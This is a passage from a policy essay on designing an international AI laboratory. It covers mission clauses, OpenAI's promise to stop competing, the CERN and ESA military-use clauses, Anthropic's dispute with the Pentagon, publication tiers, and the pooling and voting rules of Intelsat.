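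Politicians usually justify this spending with technological sovereignty, a country's ability to use and develop a technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. It is much easier to raise money for sovereignty than for slowing the AI race. Suppose a country could pay €1 billion to reduce the risk of an AI disaster, and the reduction was worth €10 billion to the world. If 5 per cent of that benefit went to the country paying, it would receive only €500 million, so every country would prefer that another one paid. A country that spent the same €1 billion on a laboratory at home would keep most of the jobs, start-ups and trained researchers.

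A laboratory also gives politicians a visible project to open and companies a chance to sell their products. AMD can hope to find customers for its chips, and Schwarz Digits for its cloud services. A successful slowdown has no similar group of supporters, because voters cannot see a disaster that did not happen.

Yet Europe has practical reasons to seek sovereignty. According to a Commission report cited by McNeil, the five largest cloud providers in the European Union are all American, and this dependence exposes data to access from abroad and puts services at risk of interruption. European leaders fear that foreign suppliers could "weaponize" the technology, and China has already restricted supplies of minerals the sector needs.

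*Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis of the earlier Franco-German plan by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds data theft and unfavourable terms of trade to the list. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, argues that Europe's NATO members must be able to use advanced AI in defence without the United States.

A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign AI model could lose access to it in a trade dispute. The government also has little influence over how carefully the developer tests the next version. If only two countries could build the most capable AI, every other country would have to accept their terms, including their decisions about risk. A third supplier could make the world safer by reducing this dependence, even if it did not slow the race.

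But sovereignty in this sense requires a model that is good enough, and most public services don't need the best model in the world. The best model could soon cost far more than a good enough one. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a laboratory that spends €100 million on a frontier model in 2027 would need about €15 billion for one in 2031. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold every two years, so reproducing the 2027 model in 2031 would cost about €1 million. Neither trend is certain to continue, but even if both were much slower, the two kinds of model would require very different budgets within a few years.

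A laboratory whose mission was to stay at the frontier would therefore have to keep asking its members for more money, and each request would give politicians another reason to cite a rival as justification. If its mission were instead to maintain a dependable alternative, it would need a fairly steady budget, much of it for security, maintenance and trained staff.

Some uses may require more than a good-enough model. A country that has to defend its networks against attackers with frontier models may need something close to the frontier, and ICDS wants advanced models for the battlefield too. People also get used to better tools, so performance that satisfies a ministry in 2027 may seem useless in 2031. These objections justify updating the target, but not a general promise to lead. One way to update it is to list the services the laboratory must be able to sustain and review the list every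 two years.

### Concorde, Airbus and the European proposals

Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was an earlier European prestige project. Britain and France agreed to develop it in a 1962 treaty that had no withdrawal clause. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, but it feared that France could sue for damages, so it carried on. Costs rose to several times the first estimates, and only the two countries' national airlines bought the aircraft.

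Concorde also drew other countries into a race. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, just after Pan Am took options on Concorde. The Soviet Union flew its Tu-144 in December 1968, two months before Concorde's first flight. The United States Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971, and American companies went on to dominate the market for ordinary airliners. The United States lost little by leaving the race, because being first in supersonic travel turned out to be worth little. AI is much more useful than supersonic travel, so a country that left an AI race could lose more. But the founders of a laboratory face the same temptation to assume that being first is valuable before working out what it would bring.

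"Airbus for AI", the proposal by Tan, Jackson, Berjon and Coyle, takes its name from a European aircraft project that was more successful than Concorde. Airbus had to sell to airlines that could buy from Boeing instead, and this kept it from becoming a prestige project like Concorde. Needing customers may be a good safeguard for a laboratory too, since customers care whether a product works and seldom care which country made it. But a laboratory built on that model could give Europe independence and useful products and still become a strong new competitor in AI, as Airbus did in aircraft.

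CFG's longer blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, leans in the same direction. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body under EU law, and argues that this form would let the laboratory act like a start-up. The laboratory would receive public contributions and earn money from industry programmes, technology licences and renting out compute. The blueprint's contents list includes a section on an international institution that "advances European goals", with founding members from outside the EU and tiers of membership that would let more countries join later. CFG estimates the cost to be at least €10 billion a year, about 25 times what EFAI will have.

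Licence income could pull such a laboratory away from openness. It can charge for a technique only while others cannot get it free, so publishing would lose it income. If licences funded a large part of its budget, its managers would also have to watch what competitors were selling. EFAI's promise of open science avoids some of this pressure but does not cover the companies that its research is meant to create. The Frontier AI initiative's backers planned to hand over successful ventures once "private capital can take over". A mission clause binds the laboratory, but the companies that the laboratory founds could still be careless unless the clause also attaches conditions to licences and spin-offs.

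Some European aims make no reference to rank. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, asks how Europe can build agency and economic strength, protect its citizens from shocks caused by AI, and create robust public institutions. A laboratory could serve the last two aims without training the best model. Economic strength is more ambiguous, since Europe might achieve it by using AI well or by outselling American developers.

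### Four tests for a mission clause

A mission clause should help a future council decide between two courses of action when both have supporters. Four questions show whether it can. Does the wording refer to a rival or to the laboratory's rank? Could the laboratory succeed even if someone else were ahead? Does the clause exclude any research? Does it establish when work must stop?

| Wording | Rival or rank | Success while others lead | Excluded research | Stopping rule |
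|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN convention, 1953: research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" | None | Possible | Military work | None |
| Frontier AI initiative: "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world" | First in funding | Possible in science, impossible in funding | None in this aim | None in this aim |
| EFAI: "open, world-class, non-profit AI research lab" | A vague rank | Possible | None in this aim | None in this aim |
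| CFG's suggested mission: interpretability, robustness and human agency | None | Possible | None | None |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018: AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | A place at the "cutting edge" | Possible, if OpenAI helps others succeed | None, only harmful uses | Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI |

The European wordings come from announcements and a think tank's advice, so it would be unfair to expect them to be as precise as a treaty. They still matter because negotiators often begin with the words their leaders have already used in public.

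"Best funded" is the riskiest phrase in the table. Another government or donor could take the title by spending more, and the laboratory would then have failed at something unrelated to the quality of its research. "World-class" is less risky because many institutions can be world-class at once. But politicians who want a bigger budget can read it as "as good as OpenAI", so the phrase is too ambiguous to settle an argument.

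CFG recommends replacing the general ambition with research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), robustness and human agency. This is a considerable improvement, since a laboratory can make a model easier to understand even if it didn't build it. CFG also hopes that a non-profit would escape the pressure to "release or perish" that it sees in leading companies. Yet in the same analysis, CFG praises the "best funded" ambition and calls urgent action the only way to avoid missing the opportunity. A council could therefore cite the analysis to support either patience or haste.

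Leaving rivals out of the mission clause is not enough either. In 1956, governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the task of seeking to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. The statute doesn't mention rank or competitors, but it makes promoting the technology part of the agency's job. An AI laboratory with a similar mission could speed up AI development even with good intentions.

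For a laboratory that is supposed to calm a race, a clause that meets all four tests might read as follows:

> The Laboratory shall develop methods that make advanced AI systems easier to understand, test and control. It shall judge its success by others' use of these methods. It shall not train a general-purpose model more capable than those already available to the public, or develop systems for automating AI research. It shall suspend any project that exceeds these limits and resume it only after independent reviewers publicly confirm that the project complies.

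This clause refers to other developers' models only to set a ceiling on the laboratory's own. If the frontier slows down, so does the laboratory, whereas a laboratory with a duty to be the best would treat the slowdown as a chance to overtake. The ceiling would also apply when a newcomer draws level with the leader, which seemed to be the worst case in the race model.

A capability ceiling has drawbacks. Many good researchers want to work on the most capable systems, and some methods of control may only be testable on models stronger than any the public can use. To study those models, the laboratory would need an agreement with a company, which Ho and colleagues expected to be difficult to negotiate. A single ranking of models could also hide a dangerous ability, since a model may be worse than its competitors at writing but much better at finding security flaws. The council would therefore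 need separate ceilings for a few dangerous abilities, with tests that it updates as models change.

Such a laboratory would also do little for sovereignty. Governments that want both sovereignty and safety research could divide the work between two institutions, one maintaining good-enough models for public services and the other studying safety. If they put both aims into one clause, they should state which takes priority. Otherwise the aim with the larger budget and more vocal supporters will probably take priority.

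### Advancing some kinds of AI before others

William MacAskill's proposal for an international AGI project would limit research more ambitiously. The project would practise differential development, advancing protective or low-risk capabilities first and holding back dangerous ones. It would limit AI that can automate AI research and move ahead with AI that helps people forecast events and deliberate.

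AI that automates AI research gets special treatment because it could set off the intelligence explosion, which MacAskill expects to be the most dangerous period. Better forecasting, by contrast, could give governments more warning of danger. Tools for deliberation might help states negotiating a slowdown compare proposals and find terms every side can accept.

However, one model may do all of these things, and MacAskill himself doubts that the two kinds of capability can be separated. A system that forecasts whether a new battery will reach the market by 2030 has to read technical papers, judge which results are reliable, write code to analyse data and estimate which approach will work. A system that chooses the next experiment in an AI laboratory needs much the same skills. Training a model on batteries instead of neural networks may delay the transfer of these skills to AI research, but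 is unlikely to prevent it.

A laboratory could try to build a model that is good at forecasting and deliberation but not at AI research in three ways. It could leave papers and code about AI out of the training data, though this would weaken the model's general programming skills and a user could supply the missing papers later. It could reward the model during training only for forecasting and deliberation, which would leave it less practised at running experiments. Or it could train a general model and restrict its use, for example by blocking requests to design or train other models. The last method preserves the most useful abilities but fails as soon as someone steals the weights. It is also hard to combine with open science, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the restrictions.

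The four early priorities of the Frontier AI initiative don't divide neatly into safe and dangerous. Agentic AI is close to the capability that MacAskill wants to limit, since research is a long task with many steps. Reinforcement learning is a general training method that can improve almost any skill, including research. Physical AI and world models seem further away, because learning to handle parcels doesn't teach a robot to design neural networks. But a world model could also serve as a simulator for training agents. A European laboratory that wanted to follow MacAskill's advice would therefore have to judge individual projects rather than whole fields.

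Research on reliability can be just as ambiguous. CFG argues that trustworthy systems achieve higher adoption rates and cites a figure of 26 per cent from the consulting firm Deloitte. If that is right, this research will bring developers more customers and perhaps more money for their next model. It may still be worth doing, because unreliable models can cause harm and are harder to control. But a council should not assume that research labelled as safety work leaves the speed of the race unchanged.

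Differential development therefore works better as a procedure than as a fixed list. Before each large project, the laboratory could estimate how much the project would help AI research and how much it would help protection. It could also test the finished model's AI research skills before giving anyone access. If the model turned out to be much better at AI research than expected, the laboratory would withhold it and change the training. Such tests would miss some dangers and delay some harmless work, but they would give members evidence to debate.

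They are also easiest to apply to narrow systems. A program that only forecasts energy demand carries little risk of automating AI research, while a general agent that can use a computer carries a great deal. A laboratory that built only narrow systems would give up some of the prestige of general AI and probably some funding.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI once made the kind of promise to stop that an international laboratory's charter would need. In April 2018, while still a non-profit, it warned in its published Charter of a race to AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two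 years" as a typical trigger.

In the race model's terms, this is a promise that the runner-up will merge with the leader. In the worked example, such a merger cut the risk of disaster by two-thirds. The promise could achieve this without a treaty, a new laboratory or any payment by the leader. If every serious developer made and kept it, the race might end just as it became most dangerous.

OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met, and it is still a leading competitor. In 2021, several of its former employees founded Anthropic. Anthropic described itself as a safety company and would have been an obvious candidate for assistance, but the two companies became direct rivals.

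OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to combining in November 2023. OpenAI's directors had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Reuters reported that they approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging the companies. Amodei declined. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within days. The approach followed a dispute over Altman's leadership, not a finding that Anthropic was about to build AGI, so it did not test the promise. But the episode suggests that a board that tried to keep the promise against the wishes of its staff and investors would face similar pressure to back down.

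OpenAI could stay in the race without openly breaking its word, because almost every part of the Charter's condition for stopping was open to interpretation. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody can measure whether a project has a better-than-even chance of building such systems within two years, and outsiders can't see its unreleased models. The condition also required the rival to come close "before we do", so OpenAI had to judge which of them was ahead. Two developers could each sincerely believe they were ahead, and then neither would have to stop.

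OpenAI also kept the decision for itself. If its directors concluded that a competitor was safer and closer to AGI, they would have had to give up revenue, influence and the work their employees had joined to do. Few people judge well when one answer would make them lose so much. The Charter made an honest decision harder still by declaring that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence the technology, which could be used to justify competing for as long as anyone else did.

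An organisation that controls its own mission can also rewrite it. OpenAI described its mission in its US tax return for 2023 as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but left out the word "safely" in its return for 2024. The newer wording resembles the mission statement in the 2018 Charter, so the change is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended. But OpenAI didn't need a vote of outsiders to make the change, whereas amending a treaty normally requires one.

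A public laboratory could make a similar promise more credible. Its member states could name the evaluators in advance and define the trigger as a test result, such as another developer's model completing most of a fixed set of month-long research projects without help. The evaluators would publish their finding, and the laboratory would have to stop its competing training runs within 30 days unless a large majority of members voted to continue. The laboratory would therefore stop competing if its members did nothing, whereas OpenAI's inaction allowed the competition to continue. The statutes could also guarantee the researchers' salaries for several years, so they would not have to choose between safety and their jobs.

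Governments would still be partly self-interested. A European council might accept that it should assist a safer project but refuse to help one in California or Beijing, especially if the laboratory's founders had presented it to voters as a way to escape dependence on those places. The members could reduce this reluctance by agreeing beforehand what they would receive in return for stopping, such as guaranteed access to the other project's models and a place among its overseers. If the laboratory had been founded to secure those terms rather than to win the race, it could stop without admitting defeat, because it would have achieved its purpose.

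## Can a charter keep military work out?

A laboratory that had promised to stop competing could still alarm other countries if its members' armies used the models it had already built. A peaceful-purposes clause, which keeps military work out of an institution, can reduce that fear, but only if outsiders expect it to last. CERN has kept its clause for more than 70 years. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a clause that sounds just as strict, yet it now runs a programme for intelligence and reconnaissance.

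### CERN's rule and where it came from

A single sentence in Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them "generally available".

CERN's ban on military work and its requirement to publish support each other. An army gains most from a discovery that its enemies don't know about, and CERN cannot provide one if everyone can read its results. Publication also makes the ban easier to check, because physicists in other member countries would notice if a group of colleagues stopped publishing. The ban protects publication because an organisation with defence contracts would soon have results to hide.

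Other articles of CERN's convention further restrict military work. CERN must limit itself to research on high-energy particles and closely related cooperation, so its council could not simply add a weapons programme. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and its directors may not accept gifts with conditions that conflict with its purposes.

A clause in CERN's convention kept weapons work out of the laboratory, but members remain free to do military work at home. Britain tested its first atomic bomb nine months before governments signed the convention, and France tested one in 1960 as a CERN member. Members can also withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

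Seifert traces the clause to both principle and calculation, in an essay he calls "a patchwork of inferences". He gives much of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, CERN's first general secretary. Amaldi had avoided research on nuclear fission in 1942 to stay out of the war effort. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago, shocked by the secrecy around his old colleague Enrico Fermi's work.

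In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who had worked at Los Alamos, persuaded UNESCO to support regional laboratories. Seifert believes the United States had its own reasons to help, because a large European laboratory with accelerators but no reactors would advance science useful to Americans while slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. He also suggests that the laboratory delayed the French bomb by 2 to 10 years, but gives no evidence for that figure. If he is right about the motives, the clause suited both idealists who disliked secrecy and a superpower that wanted fewer nuclear-armed states. A similar clause for an AI laboratory may not get superpower support, because the superpowers want AI for their own armed forces.

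CERN also applies its rule to AI. Its general principles for the use of AI permit "non-military purposes only". Its AI strategy for 2026–2030 does not mention military use, though it refers to CERN's reputation for neutrality. The strategy favours open science and open-source software "while protecting critical assets and data", so even CERN does not intend to release everything.

### How ESA came to work on defence

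ESA's convention, in force since 1980, limits the agency to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". The space lawyer Sarah Madden, quoted in Parsonson's *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*, explains that "peaceful" can mean either non-military or merely non-aggressive. Under the second, broader meaning, ESA can work for armies as long as the purpose is defensive. Madden says that the agency stayed out of security and defence in its early years but has followed the broader meaning for at least the last 20 years.

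ESA told Parsonson that it and its members have "consistently" understood the words to prohibit only aggressive activities. Its early restraint does not contradict this, since an agency can avoid work that its rules allow. But when its members gave it an explicit defence mandate in November 2025, ESA (2025) called this "an historic change", which is surprising if its reading had never changed.

The latest steps took less than a year. In June 2025, ESA's Council passed a resolution allowing a new programme, European Resilience from Space, to proceed (ESA, 2025). That November, ministers from the member states met as the Council in Bremen, funded the programme, and adopted a resolution affirming that the agency could develop technologies and systems "for security and defence", as quoted in ESA slides. The director general of ESA described the programme's aims as navigation, secure communications,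 and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Harici reports that the programme received about €1.2 billion, or 5 per cent of ESA's budget. In January 2026 the agency appointed the head of a new directorate that will serve its members' security and defence priorities.

ESA's announcement of the Bremen decisions gives no vote count. Litnarovych's *Europe Enters New Era of Space Militarization* reports that ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, described support among the 23 members as nearly unanimous. ESA's convention required far less support than that. A majority of all members, 12 of the 23, can accept an optional programme such as this one. The convention sets no special majority for policy resolutions, so a simple majority of those voting can pass them. Deleting "peaceful" from the convention would have required all 23 members to agree.

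The members therefore got what they wanted without changing the text. This was not necessarily improper, because international law allows a treaty to be interpreted in light of its members' later practice if that practice shows that they agree on its meaning. Any member that disagreed could have demanded arbitration. Russia and China, as outsiders, had no such right, although such a clause most needs to reassure outsiders.

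Defence work also brings in money. The German defence ministry is contributing about €292 million to ESA, according to DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025). Parsonson reports that members pledged €167 million for one part of the new programme, against a request for €100 million. ESA's human and robotic exploration received €2.9 billion, against a target of €3.7 billion. These figures don't prove that one programme took money from the other, but an AI laboratory that needed chips would have a financial reason to take on defence work.

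CERN's wording is better than ESA's because "work for military requirements" defines the work by its customer, whether that customer plans to attack or to defend. But wording may explain only part of the contrast between the two organizations. Armies have little use for the Higgs boson but a lot of use for satellite images, so CERN has been much less tempted to do military work. AI is closer to satellites than to particle physics in its usefulness to armies.

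Negotiators who prefer the word "peaceful" can define it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military measures, listing bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. Its main members can also inspect one another's stations at any time.

### Conditions on help and on money

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance "to further any military purpose". A country that receives help for a nuclear project must promise not to use it for military purposes and must accept inspections. If the country breaks its promise, the agency can withdraw materials and equipment.

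The condition applies only to the assistance, not to everything the country does, so states with nuclear weapons can be members. An AI laboratory could use the same principle to admit the United States or China without first asking them to give up military AI. But the condition would be harder to enforce for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and take it back, but they can't measure a model this way, and a country that returned one copy might have kept another.

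A 2021 European Union regulation requires projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The rule concerns a project's aim, so researchers can develop a drone to inspect crops even if an army might adapt the design. The rule would apply to EFAI, the new European laboratory, only in projects that Horizon Europe funds.

In January 2024, the European Commission suggested dropping the civil-only rule from parts of the next programme as one of three options for supporting dual-use research, which serves both civilians and armies. In July 2025, it proposed a programme for 2028–2034 open to such research. A majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can approve the change. Unlike a rule in a founding treaty, the present rule also expires with its programme, at the end of 2027, so its supporters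 have to get it renewed every seven years.

### Why AI is harder to keep civilian

A result from CERN is usually many steps away from a weapon, while an army may be able to use an AI model without changing it. A model that can summarise insurance claims can also summarise intercepted messages. Anthropic sells Claude to offices and programmers around the world, and the US defence department began using it for military purposes in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

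Publication is also a weaker safeguard for AI than for physics. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, any member can secretly train the model further on its own classified data and keep the resulting military version to itself. The state with the most chips and the best secret data gains the most. If the laboratory withholds the weights, its members have a private advantage that outsiders may fear. The two halves of CERN's rule therefore conflict in an AI laboratory.

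A charter can ban four different things, and each ban has its own gaps:

| Ban | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | A project designed for an army, such as guidance for a drone | A civil model that an army later adopts |
| Military funding | A defence ministry choosing projects by paying for them | The same project paid for by a research ministry |
| Military use of results | An army running the laboratory's model | Secret use of a downloaded copy |
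| Transfer to defence ministries | Direct delivery, special versions and training for soldiers | Delivery through a contractor or another ministry |

Suppose the laboratory builds a model that finds software flaws so that hospitals can repair them. A military cyber unit wants to use it to find flaws in another country's power grid. The ban on military research does not apply, because the laboratory built the model for hospitals. The funding ban does not apply either if health ministries paid for the model. The transfer ban stops the laboratory from giving the model to the cyber unit, but the unit might get it from an interior ministry. Only the ban on military use covers the unit's use of the model.

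That ban is also the hardest to enforce. Auditors can find military money in the laboratory's accounts, and scientists from other countries can read its project plans, but nobody outside an army can see what the army runs on a classified network. Existing treaties offer little help. CERN's publication rule lets armies read its results like anyone else, and ESA's convention lets members use the agency's inventions "for their own purposes" free of charge.

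The laboratory would have more control if it kept its models on its own servers and let users send requests to them, because it could check who the users were and refuse some of them. Armies would also have a reason to stay away, since few commanders would send secret plans to a computer that other governments' staff could inspect. That risk might deter more military use than the ban itself. A member that obtained the weights could avoid the risk by running the models on its own computers, so the ban also depends on how well the laboratory protects the weights.

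### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A US dispute shows how a government can respond when an AI developer limits military use of its technology. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the defence department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court's account, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

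In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. CGTN (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received this designation before. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Officials had also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to prioritise orders it considers necessary for defence.

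Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. On 28 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. That ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

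The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but it has a serious argument that a supplier should not decide this. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". People who share Anthropic's worries may still prefer elected governments to set the limits on armies.

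A treaty would answer this objection, because governments would set the limits themselves. It could also change what a demand for "any lawful use" covers, since a use that a state has renounced by treaty is no longer clearly lawful. The protection would vary by country. American courts, for example, often cannot enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to implement it.

The government used its power as a customer rather than seizing Claude or forcing Anthropic to change it. A customer's power would matter less to a laboratory that sold nothing to armies, but the laboratory's suppliers might be more vulnerable. A cloud company with large defence contracts might drop the laboratory to protect those contracts.

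The slow pace of the courts is also worrying. The removal order came only ten days after Hegseth's ultimatum, while the ruling in San Francisco came almost six months later. A judge there had temporarily blocked part of the government's action in March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation it was reviewing. According to MeriTalk, that court was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a conflict. A laboratory in a host country at war could expect similar caution from the courts.

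### How much to publish

CERN's example suggests that an AI laboratory should publish as much as it can, but openness also spreads dangerous abilities. If the laboratory published the weights of its flaw-finding model, hospitals could use it, but so could any army or criminal group with enough chips. No state would have a secret advantage, yet everyone's networks might be less safe, and nobody could recall the copies once they were published.

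The usual reply is to offer different levels of access. The laboratory could publish its safety methods and test results, let approved users send requests to its models, and let a few researchers examine the weights of the most dangerous models on site. Chatham House notes that researchers who study how models work inside may not need the newest one, so they could do much of this research on public models.

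Tiered access reduces the spread of dangerous models, but it reintroduces some of the secrecy that CERN's founders wanted to avoid. If members' defence ministries choose who gets which level of access, outsiders will assume that they are keeping the best models for themselves. The laboratory could partly offset this secrecy by announcing every large model it trained, publishing what the model could do, and listing the institutions with access to it. Rivals would then know which models existed and who was using them, without getting the models themselves.

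Tiers seem the better choice for a laboratory near the frontier, where one release could give many groups a new ability to do harm. A laboratory that kept its models less capable than those already public, as the mission clause suggested above would require, could publish far more, because its models would add little to what armies could already download. The exception would be a model with one unusually dangerous skill.

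### Provisions that could make the ban last

A laboratory's location can reduce the pressure on it. CERN's convention could not take effect until Switzerland, the neutral host, had ratified it. But CERN's site later spread into France, a nuclear power, and the laboratory did not turn to military work, so a host need not be neutral. It matters more whether the host wants the laboratory's products for its own army, as any country with a large military AI programme probably would. A charter should also specify where the computers are. CERN's AI strategy relies on bought hardware and outside computing centres for some of its needs. If a laboratory in Geneva rented servers in Virginia, the American government could put pressure on the company that owned them.

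Legal immunity would protect the laboratory from some orders that a host country can give an ordinary company. Chatham House argues that CERN is better insulated from political pressure than any national laboratory because it is an intergovernmental organisation funded directly by governments. Under CERN's *Protocol inzake de voorrechten en immuniteiten*, member states grant it the immunities it needs for its official activities, referring specifically to the purposes in Article II. A laboratory with a similar agreement could argue that military work falls outside those activities and is therefore not covered by its immunity. This evidence comes mostly from legal texts, because host countries have had little reason to take control of a particle accelerator. Immunity also would not have stopped the measure that hurt Anthropic, because a government can still decide what its own departments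 and contractors use.

The case for a duty to publish rests on CERN's long record, but it is weaker for AI because releasing model weights is dangerous. A duty to publish the laboratory's contracts, funding sources, large training runs and lists of users would be less risky, and could expose military research and funding even if the models stayed closed. This duty should have no general exception for national security, because defence ministries would be the first to use that exception.

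Requiring unanimity for amendments protects the text of the ban. Governments revised CERN's convention in 1971 to allow a second laboratory, but they left the sentence on military work unchanged from 1953. Companies can abandon such limits much more easily. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

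ESA's members also needed unanimity to amend their convention, but they avoided an amendment by reinterpreting one word. A charter could prevent this by requiring unanimity for any new interpretation of the military clause and for any project with a defence customer. It could let two-thirds of the members tighten the clause, so one government could not block a new safeguard. If a member challenged a project as military, the laboratory would have to suspend it until a court or arbitrator had ruled.

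## What would members pool, and who would control it?

A ban on military work applies only inside the laboratory, so its value depends on how much the members contribute. They could pool money, compute, staff, research results or the weights of existing models. Pooling slows a race only if it takes resources away from rival projects or removes a state's fear of being left out.

Pooling chips and staff can take resources away from existing AI developers. A chip does one job at a time and few engineers work for two laboratories, so a company that contributes 1,000 chips or 50 engineers weakens its own project. Money has this effect only if it would otherwise have gone to a competing project. A government that funds the laboratory with a new tax, for example, takes nothing away from existing developers.

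Research results and model weights are different, because a member can share them and still keep them. Goldstein and Salib point out that one country's use of a model does not hinder another's. Sharing a model therefore narrows the gap between the leader and the runner-up. In the race model, a narrower gap increases the risk unless enmity falls too. Enmity might well fall, since a state with a guaranteed copy of the best model has less to fear from coming second, though it would still need enough chips to run the copy.

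### Intelsat's first agreement

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a useful precedent because its members pooled a technology with both commercial and strategic value. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, where the Americans were ahead.

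The telephone company AT&T already planned a satellite network that would have served mainly rich countries, but the American government wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962, Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a global system with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

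The result was a temporary agreement. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the text and the list of shares. Each member's quota fixed its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, apparently by mistake.) The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which increased the American share.

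The United States could win ordinary votes alone. But 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the number of extra votes needed fell to 8.5, which those three allies could just provide. All the members except the United States had 39 votes in total and could decide nothing important without it.

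Existing members gave up quota in proportion to their shares to make room for new members. New members' quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total, so their joining could not reduce the American share below about 50.6 per cent. Comsat held the American votes and also managed the system, so the largest shareholder chose most of the contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the members' approval.

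Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in its satellite system free of charge. The UK Treaty Series text excludes inventions related to launchers, which were similar to rockets that could carry nuclear warheads. The members therefore shared the satellites, while the United States kept its rocket technology to itself. An AI laboratory could not separate civilian from military technology as easily.

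### How the United States lost its majority

The temporary agreement required the members to negotiate a permanent one. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. According to Forethought, the United States accepted the renegotiation because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite.

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973 and tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites. No governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much the member used the system. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or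 all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held.

Under these rules, the United States lost both its majority and its veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, it could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision. Comsat also had to give up managing the system within six years, and the agreement included a procedure for members to set up separate systems.

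Intelsat's members gained a good deal from pooling. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its membership grew from 11 countries in 1964 to 65 in 1969. The United States got the system it wanted for reaching developing countries. Its allies got access to the technology, a return on their investment and a say in how the system developed. They also got a share of the contracts when their companies could match other bidders on quality and price. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

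Intelsat supports MacAskill and Hadshar's conclusion that a multilateral project can build a strategically important technology, but it is weaker evidence that pooling slows a race. The United States founded Intelsat partly to win a quick victory in the space race, and the allies who joined could not have built a competing system at the time. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought reports that Intersputnik remained small, but also that the Soviet Union had little need for an international system because most of its long-range communications were domestic. China has a much stronger reason to build its own AI than the Soviet Union had to build an international satellite system.

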